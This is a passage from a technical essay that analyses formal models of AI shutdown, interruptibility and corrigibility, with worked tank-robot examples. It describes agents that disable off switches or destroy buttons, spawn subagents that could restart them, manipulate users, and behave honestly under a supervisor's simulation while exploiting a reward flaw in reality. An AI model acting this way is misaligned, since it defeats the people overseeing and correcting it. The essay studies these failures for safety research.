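for every move a by the agent and every reply h by the person, while the environment evolves exogenously. A cut wire now fails the test, because the status after the press is still ON.

This rule states persistence explicitly. Inertness follows only if "exogenously" means that S′_env is the same for every a, since the formula itself allows the agent's move to affect S′_env. Because the rule holds for every reply, it also prevents people from turning the agent back on. The function f returns a single next state, so a modeller who wants random rain must let f return probabilities or include the future weather in S_env.

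The new region has a consequence for the weights. The 2025 proof sets U₂ to 0 whenever the agent waits. But people might approve an action that damages the switch, such as replacing the robot's control panel, and U₂ could then be as low as −1. If the proof has to cover that case, the condition on α₁ becomes

α₁ > ½α₂ + α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

With the weights from the earlier example, the right-hand side is 3 + 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 9.5, so α₁ = 8 is no longer enough. The workshop version keeps the original condition, which lacks the term ½α₂. It would need either this term or an assumption that approved actions leave the switch intact.

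### A frozen world with frozen subagents

Both versions define the many-round game in almost the same way. The state is now (S_env, Θ), where Θ lists the descriptions of all active subagents, such as their code, weights or prompts. The agent can add to the list with a "spawn" action. Choosing OFF leads to an absorbing state that gives u_o in each remaining round. The workshop version drops the ON/OFF status and moving environment of its one-round game.

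The many-round game also has a control meter L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far people have lost control. In each round, L rises by an amount that depends on how risky the agent's action is, plus random noise. Nayebi specifies that both the state and L are absorbing after shutdown, meaning that neither changes again.

An absorbing state (S_env, Θ) never changes, so the rain and everything the subagents were doing stop. The subagents remain on the list of active subagents but can't affect anything. The model therefore doesn't distinguish between a shutdown that stops the subagents and one that leaves them running.

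Suppose the tank robot has spawned a program that controls an inlet valve, and a fault in the program raises the flood risk to 0.3 per step. Over a long horizon with γ = 0.9, being off is worth 10 in the frozen world. If shutdown also stops the program, only the rain can flood the tank, and being off is worth 5.26. If the program keeps running, being off is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 2.70. Keeping the robot on is worth 6, so shutdown looks better in the frozen model even when it would leave the faulty program unattended.

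The control meter also freezes, so it would not rise if a subagent kept locking people out of their own systems. Nayebi suggests penalising late shutdown by multiplying u_o by 1 − L. This works if u_o is positive. If u_o is −1, the agent gets −1 per round for shutting down at L = 0 but −0.5 for shutting down at L = 0.5, so the factor rewards delay.

### A transition rule for a world that goes on

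The following rule combines the workshop version's status with the list of subagents. It is a reconstruction and not part of either version. Each state is (E, q, Θ), where E is the environment, q is the original agent's status and Θ is the list of active subagents. The shutdown region contains only the states in which q is off and Θ is empty. Inside the region,

P((E′, off, ∅) | (E, off, ∅), a) = K(E′ | E).

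This has the same form as the combined formula for the tank. If the original agent is off but some subagents are still active, the state lies outside the region, and

P((E′, q′, Θ′) | (E, off, Θ), a) = K_sub(E′, q′, Θ′ | E, Θ).

The law K_sub includes everything the subagents do. They may create further subagents or switch the original agent back on, which is why q′ can be either on or off. The original agent's action a makes no difference. K_sub also depends on what the subagents remember, so the modeller must record their memories as well as their code.

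A modeller can specify that an OFF command empties Θ at once, or that people must stop each subagent separately. Nayebi requires every subagent to shut down on request, leave the switch alone and create only subagents that do the same, and lets spawned subagents inherit the five heads. These requirements don't guarantee shutdown under the new rule, because an obedient copy on a computer that has lost its network connection never receives the command and so stays in Θ. The condition that play enters the shutdown state as soon as anyone chooses OFF would have to be relaxed to allow some number of rounds for play to reach that state.

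When subagents keep running after shutdown, people also have to check a longer period for misbehavior. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that does nothing unless a given program halts, in which case it misbehaves. A subagent could be built the same way and restart its creator years later. In the frozen game, this danger ends at shutdown.

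Nayebi suggests checking a limited number of rounds by simulation instead. In the 2025 appendix's test, an agent counts as safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4. An agent whose subagents switched it back on in 10% of runs would usually pass, although Nayebi defines safety over those rounds as a violation probability of 0.

### Rechecking the many-round theorem

The bound on the probability of failure depends least on the assumption that the world freezes at shutdown. Its proof replaces one unsafe move with waiting and compares the two runs. If the unsafe move was OFF, one of the runs continues after shutdown. The proof uses only the fact that no round's total can exceed B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ in absolute value. This holds under any law K, provided that the heads stay within their limits in every state the world can reach.

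The same step severely restricts the discount factor γ, even in the frozen game. The guaranteed gain from correcting a move must exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), the most that could be lost in later rounds. For an impact violation, the gain is at most α₄, while B_max is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, so γ must be below 1/9.

The 2025 appendix gives a limit on the discount factor γ of up to 1/3, which leaves the three larger weights out of B_max, and proposes clipping the rewards for higher values. But if each round's total must lie between −c and c, correcting a move can gain at most 2c. At γ = 1/2 or above, the later rounds could lose at least that much, so clipping every round in the same way doesn't help. At a permitted value such as γ = 0.05, the last factor in the theorem's bound is already about 168,000 for five rounds, so the bound is informative only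 if the errors are tiny.

The failure event covers only the original agent's moves. If subagents keep acting after that agent has shut down, the proof must add the probability of failure in every later round for each of them and for any subagents they create.

The bound on the loss of control needs a new argument. The proof assumes that the control meter doesn't rise on average when the agent does nothing, "since nothing changes". If the world keeps changing, people may lose control for other reasons, for example because the only operator who knows the system retires. Active subagents can also raise the meter.

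The bound is also problematic in the frozen game. L starts at 0 and cannot be negative, so if it never rises on average, it must stay at 0, which is incompatible with the random noise in its definition. The numerical guarantee is also weak, because it only limits the probability that L exceeds 0.9 within 100 rounds to exp(−0.9²/200), or about 99.6%.

The calculation of net human benefit changes most. Nayebi subtracts the value of immediate shutdown from the value of what actually happens, and calculates the former as

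E[Σ_t γᵗ u_o(S₀)].

The initial state S₀ appears in every term of the baseline, so the tank that starts dry stays dry forever without a robot. The workshop version keeps this baseline. Suppose the owners approve pumping in every round, and their utilities match the robot's reward function. Over a long horizon, the robot produces 6 against a baseline of 10, so it appears to do harm worth 4. If the baseline state follows K instead, immediate shutdown is worth 5.26, and the robot produces a benefit of 0.74.

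The proof of the net-benefit bound replaces the baseline utility with B, its largest possible value. Even for an agent that makes no errors, the bound is therefore (g − B)(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), where g is the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure. Since g can't exceed B, the bound is never positive. The theorem guarantees a benefit of at least 0 only if g equals B and the agent makes no errors.

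A baseline that follows K would allow a tighter bound, because the modeller could replace B with the discounted average utility per round after immediate shutdown. For the tank, B is 1 and this average is 0.526. With g = 0.6, the lower bound over a long horizon rises from −4 to 0.74, which equals the robot's benefit.

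## Shutdown as an event in a causal model

In Nayebi's many-round game, the agent is off as soon as anyone chooses OFF. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, instead uses a causal model with separate variables for the decision to obey and the event of being off.

A causal model of this kind is a list of variables with a rule for each. The rule computes a variable from some of the others and from random noise, and the model's diagram has an arrow from every variable that the rule uses. The agent's decisions are the exception, since their values come from its policy. A shutdown problem has two such decisions and contains the chain

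D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

- D₁ is what the agent does before anyone asks it to stop.
- H is the person's request. H = 0 asks the agent to shut down, and H = 1 lets it continue.
- D₂ is the agent's response.
- S is 0 if the agent and all its subagents have shut down.
- U is the person's utility.

A particular problem may contain more variables and arrows than these.

### Deciding to obey and being off

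Extra arrows into S can represent two situations that a model without a separate shutdown event leaves out. With an arrow from D₁ to S, the agent's earlier actions can make shutdown fail. Suppose a chatbot has started copies of itself, and with probability 0.05 one of them is out of reach. Even if the chatbot always chooses to stop, S is 0 in only 95% of cases. With an arrow from H to S, people can turn the agent off whatever it chooses at D₂.

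The separate event also affects what a designer can reward. Under Armstrong's utility indifference, the agent chooses D₁ as if no shutdown request could come. An alternative that Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, causal indifference, maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

R_N is the reward for the normal task and R_S the reward for shutting down. The expression do(H = 0) means that H is set to 0 from outside, regardless of what would otherwise determine it. The agent therefore prepares for both requests and gains nothing by influencing which one it receives.

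Let R_S be −k if S is not 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent can build a subagent that nobody can stop and that adds 2 to R_N. A utility-indifferent agent builds it. A causally indifferent agent would gain 2 in the first term and lose k in the second by building it, so it doesn't build it if k is greater than 2. If R_S depended on D₂ instead of S, the agent could build the subagent, gain the 2 and still avoid the penalty by choosing to stop. But neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep people properly informed.

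### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy π shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. Obedience: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. A request to shut down always leads to shutdown.
2. Vigilance: if E^π[U | pa_H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa_H], then H = 0. Here pa_H is the information the person has when deciding, and U_{S=0} is their utility if S is set to 0. The person asks for shutdown whenever they can expect the actual outcome to be worse than shutdown. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
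3. Caution: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down doesn't leave the person below a neutral level of utility, in expectation.

Obedience covers even requests the person would never make, because do(H = 0) imposes the request. A weaker version requires only P^π(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which any agent satisfies if its owner never asks it to stop. Both versions require only that a requested shutdown happens, so an agent that chooses to ignore requests still counts as obedient if people can reliably switch it off.

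Vigilance depends on the person as well as the agent. Someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant however little they know, and better information about the agent's plans lets them ask less often and still be vigilant. The condition still allows some manipulation, because U adds up everything that matters to the person. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The person is better off on balance, so they can be vigilant without asking for shutdown.

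### The chatbot example

*Human Control* illustrates the conditions with a chatbot that someone has trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Let l be 1 if a user values the conversation and 0 if they would rather not have it, each with probability 1/2. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (m = 1) or not (m = 0). After the user's request h, it decides whether to continue (o = 1) or stop (o = 0). The remaining rules are

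h = m ⊕ l, s = o, u = s(2l − 1).

The symbol ⊕ means that h equals l without manipulation and is the opposite of l with it. A conversation is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't, and shutdown is worth 0. The rules give these utilities for four policies:

| Policy | Utility if l = 1 | Utility if l = 0 | Expected utility | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't manipulate, obeys | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | None |
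| Doesn't manipulate, always continues | 1 | −1 | 0 | Obedience |
| Manipulates, obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | Vigilance |
| Manipulates, does the opposite of the request | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Obedience |

The last policy serves users just as well as the first, because the chatbot can work out from the distorted request what the user wants. It even satisfies vigilance, because the chatbot already stops whenever continuing would be worse, so a request would add nothing. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned. They prove that if it is also cautious, it gives the person a non-negative expected utility.

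But this policy depends on the manipulation working as expected. If users asked for what they wanted despite the manipulation, the chatbot would continue exactly when they wanted it to stop, and its expected utility would fall to −1/2. The policy in the first row would still yield 1/2. More generally, Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, under every change in people's values and behaviour that keeps them vigilant, it leaves them at least as well off as shutdown would. The tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) therefore describes obedience with vigilance as more robust than shutdown alignment.

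### Why instructable policies benefit people

A policy is beneficial if E^π[U] ≥ 0. To prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial, consider any information pa_H that the person might have. If they could expect an outcome worse than shutdown, vigilance means that they would ask for shutdown. Obedience means that the agent would then be off, so they would get exactly the outcome of shutdown. In every other case, the expected outcome is at least as good as shutdown to begin with. Setting S to 0 doesn't change pa_H, because S comes after H. Averaging over everything the person might know therefore gives

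E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, the second from caution. Without caution, an agent could satisfy the other two conditions by making itself indispensable. Suppose it has converted a company's accounts into a format that only it can read. The company's utility is −3 if it keeps the agent and −5 if it shuts the agent down, so a vigilant owner doesn't ask for shutdown, though the agent would obey if asked. Caution rules this policy out because the expected utility of shutdown is negative.

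The condition applies only to the average over all situations, though. An agent could make shutdown worth −5 in half of them and +5 in the other half, and its policy would still pass because the average is 0. Where shutdown is worth −5, the owner would keep running an agent worth −3, since shutting it down would be worse. A stricter condition, not part of the published definition, would require E^π[U_{S=0} | pa_H] ≥ 0 for all the information the owner might have.

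### Where the model hides time

S is a single event, so the model has no later moment when the agent could turn back on. Carey and Everitt say they focus on one request partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. For longer interactions, they suggest a separate shutdown problem at each timestep t, where D₂ is the agent's decision at t and D₁ is all its earlier decisions.

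Each of these problems has its own event S_t, but the definition doesn't connect one event to the next. A robot that stops whenever people ask and restarts one step later is obedient at every step. People would have to repeat the request each time. To rule this out, a modeller has to add a persistence condition such as

P(S_{t+1} = 0 | S_t = 0) = 1,

or define S = 0 as "off for good", which assumes persistence instead of deriving it.

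U_{S=0} includes everything that happens in the world after shutdown. Suppose the tank owners' utility equals the robot's reward, and the robot shuts down at the start with the tank dry. Then E[U_{S=0}] is 5.26 if the rain continues, 10 if the world freezes, and 6.22 if the robot may restart before the rain. The causal model allows any of these values, but has no variable that shows which assumption produced it. If S = 0 means only that the robot is off at one moment, the possibility of a restart raises the expected utility of shutdown and makes caution easier to satisfy.

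The modeller also chooses how to define S. Carey and Everitt acknowledge, as Soares and colleagues did, that shutdown is harder to define for more advanced systems, such as one that runs an electricity network. They say the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. Stopping its influence resembles inertness, but returning control takes time, during which the agent still has to act. A single yes-or-no event doesn't represent this handover.

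### A world that gets worse by itself

Caution compares the utility of shutdown with a fixed zero, although that utility also depends on things the agent did not affect. The tank example shows how this can go wrong. (The test and the comparison of repairs below are not from *Human Control*.) Suppose the owners regard a dry tank as normal and assign it a reward of 0 per step, with −1 for a flooded tank and −0.4 for pumping. Each reward is 1 lower than before, which lowers each value by 10 at γ = 0.9. Running is now worth −4 and being off −4.74.

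A robot that has done nothing fails the test because the rain makes E[U_{S=0}] negative. Every other policy also fails, unless the robot can make the tank almost perfectly safe before it shuts down. Fitting the drain that halves the flood risk raises the value of being off only to −3.10. No policy is beneficial either. Even a robot that pumps forever yields −4, although the owners are 0.74 better off with it than without it.

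The algorithm that Carey and Everitt propose maximises a reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If no policy satisfies caution, the algorithm has no policy to choose. Their guarantees for utility indifference and causal indifference also assume caution, so neither guarantee applies here.

With the original rewards, the same condition is too lenient. No reward is negative while the robot is off, so being off is never worth less than 0. Even the robot that damaged the tank to make itself indispensable meets the condition, because being off was still worth 1.82 after the damage.

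#### Moving the zero point

Carey and Everitt treat the choice of zero as harmless, because anyone can shift a utility function so that 0 represents the required level. If b is that level on the old scale, caution becomes

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ b.

Obedience doesn't involve utility, and vigilance compares two utilities that shift by the same amount, so neither condition changes. The proof now shows that people get at least b in expectation.

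On the scale where a dry tank counts as 0, a suitable level is b = −4.74, the value of an untouched tank that nobody pumps. The idle robot meets this level exactly, while the robot that damaged the tank fails because being off is worth −8.18. But the modeller needs the law K and the initial state of the world to find this level.

A fixed b can also be wrong for a particular deployment. In the earlier example with persistent weather, an unpumped tank is worth −2.68 on the new scale if the robot shuts down in calm weather and −5.66 if in a storm. With b = −4.74, a robot deployed and shut down in a storm fails although it has done nothing, while a robot in calm weather can do damage worth about 2 and still pass. A lower b would let the idle robot pass in the storm but permit even more damage in calm weather.

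#### Comparing with a world without the agent

The modeller can instead add an earlier decision about whether to start the agent. If U_∅ is the person's utility when nobody starts it, caution becomes

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ E[U_∅].

The matrix P_∅ of Marklund and colleagues could describe this world. The standard now changes with the weather, so the idle robot passes in a storm and the destructive one fails in calm weather. For any one deployment, this test is the same as moving the zero to b = E[U_∅], so the comparison amounts to a rule for choosing b. The theorem then guarantees that people are, in expectation, at least as well off as if nobody had started the agent. The pumping robot exceeds that standard by 0.74, which is also its value on Nayebi's net-benefit measure if the baseline follows K.

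A causal model also allows a stricter comparison, in which the modeller holds the random noise fixed, so that the same rain falls in both worlds, and requires shutdown to be no worse in every case. An agent then cannot offset harm in one case with benefits in another. But a drain that prevents hundreds of floods would also fail this test if it caused one flood when leaves blocked it.

The comparison with a world without the agent has a different problem if people change their behaviour because the agent exists. Suppose the owners would have kept the flood risk at 0.02 with a hand pump but sold the pump when the robot arrived. The tank would have been worth −1.53 without the robot and is worth −4.74 once the robot is off. The robot fails by 3.21, and no policy passes if the robot could not have prevented the sale or made up for it. The owners do depend on the robot, so one could argue that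 caution should detect this. But the test gives the same result whether the robot talked them into selling the pump or they decided on their own.

Both repairs also let an agent offset the damage it leaves behind with good it did earlier, because U includes what happened before shutdown. A robot that has already done its owners 3 units of good could leave behind up to 3 units of damage and still pass. Counting utility only from shutdown onward, in both worlds, would prevent this.

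Carey and Everitt concede that both repairs, caution and vigilance, require knowing people's true utility function, and that designers who knew it could simply build an agent to maximise it. As a partial substitute for caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects, which don't require exact knowledge of what people value. Calculating such a penalty still requires an inaction baseline, a prediction of how the world would have gone if the agent had done nothing.

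## Pausing, interrupting and destroying an agent

Carey and Everitt's shutdown event leaves open whether the agent comes back on later. People often want it to, because they stopped the agent only to get it out of trouble. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interventions as part of its task, going outside looks less rewarding than it is, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch.

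### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

To keep interruptions out of the task, Orseau and Armstrong replace the agent's policy for a time and leave its observations and rewards alone. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(s), between 0 and 1, specifies whether the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button.
- θ_t, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t.
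- π_INT is the policy that the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff.

If π is the agent's own policy, the interruptible policy is

INT(π)(a | s) = θ_t I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a | s).

During an interruption, the world still changes with probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where a is the action π_INT selects. If π_INT makes the tank robot stand idle, the tank follows the same law K for that step as it would after shutdown. But nothing in the state marks the robot as off, and it may be pumping again at the next step.

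Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. The exact definition takes the history that the interrupted agent really produces and compares two ways of continuing from there without interruptions. One follows the agent's own policy π, and the other follows the best possible policy π*. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is some sequence θ_t that tends to 1 and for which

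V_π*(history up to t) − V_π(history up to t) → 0

with probability 1. In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to tend to 0.

Whether a learning algorithm meets the definition depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After an action that earns r and leads to s′, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

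r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

which assumes that the agent will take the best action next. Sarsa moves it towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent really takes next. If someone forces a bad action on the agent, Sarsa includes it in the estimate and Q-learning does not.

Orseau and Armstrong give a small example with γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 and move to a second state, where it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces an action worth 0. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8, so Q-learning learns to move. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75 to an agent that counts them. Sarsa does count them, so it learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa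 is not. Their variant, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible because it draws a′ from the agent's own policy even when an interruption has determined the real action. They also prove the weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment.

These results assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, and those for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also require that the agent can reach every state from every other. A permanent off state violates that requirement, as does a tank that stays flooded. An agent that never comes back on cannot try every action infinitely often, so it cannot do the learning that the theorem describes.

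For the same reason, θ_t has to stay below 1 during learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the framework to several agents, explains that θ_t must leave room for learning but tend to 1 so that agents respond to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong allow, for example, θ_t = 1 − 1/log t. At step one million, an interruption would still fail to take effect about 7% of the time. These failure probabilities add up to infinity, so if someone held the button down forever, the agent would regain control infinitely often. Designers can avoid this by setting θ to 1 after training, but the agent must have stopped learning by then.

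### Overrides that depend on the whole policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the interruption scheme. A modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with one extra part, the function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s if the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is just π(a | s), and in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme it is INT(π)(a | s). Since P_A takes the entire policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects what the agent would do elsewhere before letting it proceed.

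Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can work against an override. It can steer the world towards states with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Or it can shape its policy so that the override does not trigger, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. The equation an algorithm solves determines which of these it learns.

An algorithm that directly maximises the reward it receives has an incentive to do both. Q-learning has neither incentive, because its equation contains the ordinary transition probabilities but not P_A. Its solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. Sarsa can be generalised in two ways. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the next action that the policy would have chosen, as Safe Sarsa does, and has the same solution as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action that is executed. It accounts for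 later overrides but not for the one affecting its current action, and its equations sometimes have no solution.

Suppose people override the tank robot with probability 0.5 at every step and make it stand idle. The value of a dry tank is then 0.8/0.145, or about 5.52, instead of 6. If the robot can disconnect the override beforehand for a one-off penalty of 0.2, the value of doing so is 6 − 0.2 = 5.8. A robot that maximises its real reward disconnects the override, because 5.8 is more than 5.52. A robot that solves the Q-learning equation still values a dry tank at 6, which is more than 5.8, so it does not disconnect the override.

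Because the robot doesn't account for interruptions, it also doesn't prepare for them. Suppose a small drain would lower an unpumped tank's flood risk from 0.1 to 0.08. The drain is worthless to a robot that expects to pump at every step, but with the overrides taken into account, the drain would raise the value of a dry tank from 5.52 to 5.88. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night, when the agent should arrange its work so that the pause does little harm. They think this may need a completely different solution.

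Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it has first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. After 100 million training steps, the learned policies were these:

| Algorithm | Next action used for learning | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
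|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The policy's own choice | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The executed one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None, compares total rewards | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa's result for the off switch was less stable than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies. Orseau and Armstrong had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to the fact that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about another one. Virtual Sarsa also learns about the policy it is following but still ignores overrides, so this explanation fails.

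No algorithm behaved well in both worlds, because each one either takes changes to its actions into account or ignores them. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get good behaviour in both by modelling the whisky's effect as part of the ordinary transition probabilities and the supervisor's intervention as an override. This choice also determines how a Q-learning agent treats shutdown. If the modeller includes "off" in the state and lets the tank flood as before, Q-learning assigns a value of 5.26 to being off and 6 to running, and it learns to avoid the switch. If the modeller treats the same press as an override, Q-learning never learns that the press lowers its return.

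In a third experiment, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it work on a real task. The agent can complete a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns 1 more. If the agent exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts its real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw both in simulation and in reality, and the supervisor caught them. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt prefer the first two, even though they earn less, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious.

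### A robot that people can pause or destroy

Practical guidance now treats pausing and termination as different steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends a graduated response, from throttling and pausing to isolation and then full termination. An interruption scheme cannot represent these steps because it has no status that records whether the agent is paused or terminated.

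Heitzig and Potham include such a status in their model of a robot that preserves people's power. The robot doesn't know what people want, and it measures their power over a wide range of possible goals in stages. A person's capability C_g(s) for a goal g is 1 once the goal is reached and otherwise a discounted probability of reaching it. Their power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ, with ζ > 1,

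so someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. For several people, present power is

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where h runs over the people, and those with the least power count most. Long-term power is

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ_t γᵗ 2^(−η P(s_t)))^ρ].

The positive parameters ξ, η and ρ control how strongly L penalises inequality between people, inequality over time and uncertainty. The robot favours actions that lead to a high L. With one person and all three parameters equal to 1, maximising L means minimising the expected discounted sum of 2^(−I). Before discounting, each step adds 1/8 to this sum if the person can reach eight goals and 1/4 if they can reach four.

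The model joins two games. In the first, a single person pursues goals in the world, with y bits of power if the robot is active and helping and x bits if it is not. The second game describes the robot's status, which is active, paused or destroyed, and whether its pause and destroy buttons work. The second game affects the first only through whether the robot is active. While active, the robot can enable or disable the buttons. While it is paused, only the person has a move and can wake it by pressing the pause button again. Once it is destroyed, neither can change its status.

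A working button also gives the person a choice, so the pause and destroy buttons each add 1 bit to the person's power. The robot assumes that the person pauses it with probability p and destroys it with probability q whenever they can. In Heitzig and Potham's proof, a paused robot stays paused for another step with probability p. Otherwise it wakes up or, if the destroy button works, may be destroyed. They conclude that for most parameter values the robot disables the destroy button, but enables the pause button unless p, q or the difference y − x is too large.

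For example, let x = 2, y = 3, γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and q = 0.01. The expected discounted costs are:

| Buttons that work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12.5 |
| Pause only | 6.9 |
| Pause and destroy | 14.2 |

The robot keeps only the pause button working. When it is paused, the person loses some help for a few steps, but the extra option is worth more than that help. If it is destroyed, the person loses that help forever, so the robot would leave the destroy button working only if it expected q to be below about 0.002.

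These figures use the definition of power in bits. The published proof instead gives each step a cost of y^α, with α = −ξη, where that definition implies 2^(αy). The formula resembles the one in an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where the cost is a power of the effective number of goals and not of its logarithm. With power in bits and ξη = 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to none if

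γp(2^(y−x) − 1) < 1.

The difference affects the paper's numerical example, where y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. Heitzig and Potham report that the robot allows pausing if p is below about 1/11. If 100 and 90 are bits, the corrected condition requires p to be below about 0.001, because the robot's help multiplies the number of reachable goals by 1,024. If they are numbers of goals, the robot allows pausing at any p. The 1/11 threshold is therefore unreliable, but destruction is still the worse option for the robot under either reading.

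The proof also assumes that everything that happens in the world without the robot can be summarised as a constant, x. A destroyed robot therefore leaves behind a world of fixed value, much like a terminal state whose reward the modeller has set above or below that of running. If people's skills or equipment deteriorated without the robot, x would fall over time. Heitzig and Potham also derive their measure for games that never return to an earlier state, but pausing and then waking the robot returns the game to an earlier state.

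The assumption that most affects safety is that p and q are fixed. In the off-switch game, a press is evidence that the robot's action was bad. Here a press carries no information, and the robot's help always makes people more powerful if y exceeds x. A robot with a faulty model of its own usefulness would therefore disable the destroy button just when people most need it, which violates the ban on tampering in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan for a small chance of becoming permanently corrupted, after which power would count with the opposite sign in its model, but they don't show that this would keep the button working.

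### Who may switch the agent back on

The pause and destroy buttons both stop the robot from acting. They differ in whether anyone can undo this. The persistence condition from the tank example has no place for the distinction, because it contains only the agent's action a. A modeller can add the person's action h, which has "restart" as one of its possible values, and require that for every world state w, every a and every h other than restart,

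Σ_w′ P((off, w′) | (off, w), a, h) = 1.

This is persistence against the agent only, meaning that nothing the agent does can switch it back on, but a person still can. Full persistence requires the equation to hold for h = restart too. Heitzig and Potham's paused states satisfy the weaker condition, and their destroyed state satisfies the full one. They don't state either condition separately, so the formula is an interpretation of their game.

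The other two conditions change accordingly. Inertness must hold for each h, including restart, so that an agent that is off can neither block nor hasten its return. The law for the world may now depend on what people do, which gives

P((off, w′) | (off, w), a, h) = K(w′ | w, h) for every a and every h other than restart.

The weaker condition separates a paused robot from one that is "playing dead", which leaves its apparent off state by its own action. It also excludes Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions while θ_t is below 1, because the agent may regain control while the person is still holding the button. Nayebi's workshop rule also rules out restarts by people, which is stricter than necessary for many machines.

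Owners can benefit considerably from being able to restart the robot. In the earlier example with persistent weather, where an unpumped tank floods only in storms, a lasting shutdown in calm weather is worth 7.32. If the owners can restart the robot as soon as a storm begins, in time to pump, and switch it off again afterwards, being off in calm weather is worth 8.71. The robot then pumps only when needed, and the owners never lose the tank. During a storm, a robot with the same reward function would refuse a lasting shutdown but accepts this arrangement, because it is allowed to pump until the storm ends.

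In an ordinary MDP, however, the transition probabilities include people's choices. A robot that people restart half the time therefore has the same transition probabilities as the robot in the tank's restart calculation, which wakes by itself half the time. Persistence fails for both, and no analysis of the transition matrix can tell them apart. To distinguish them, the modeller has to represent people as a second player, as Heitzig and Potham do, or record in the state who pressed the button.

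The condition also leaves the agent free to influence, before it stops, how likely people are to restart it. A robot could leave a message on a screen saying that the tank will flood unless someone restarts the robot. A true warning is part of a responsible handover, but if the warning is false, or if the robot damaged the drain to make it true, the robot has arranged its own restart without acting while off.

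A subagent can get around the condition in the same way. If the robot has built a machine that persuades a person to press the restart button, h is restart and the condition holds. If the machine can press the button itself, the condition fails, because the machine belongs to w and the robot can come back on without a person choosing to restart it.

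## Shutdown as the end of a trajectory

A paused robot can come back on, so a modeller has to specify who may restart it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) avoids this question by treating shutdown as final, and classifies trajectories by how long the agent runs. A trajectory is a sequence of state-action pairs, one per timestep, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, based on the agent's own beliefs.

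### Preventing or causing a press

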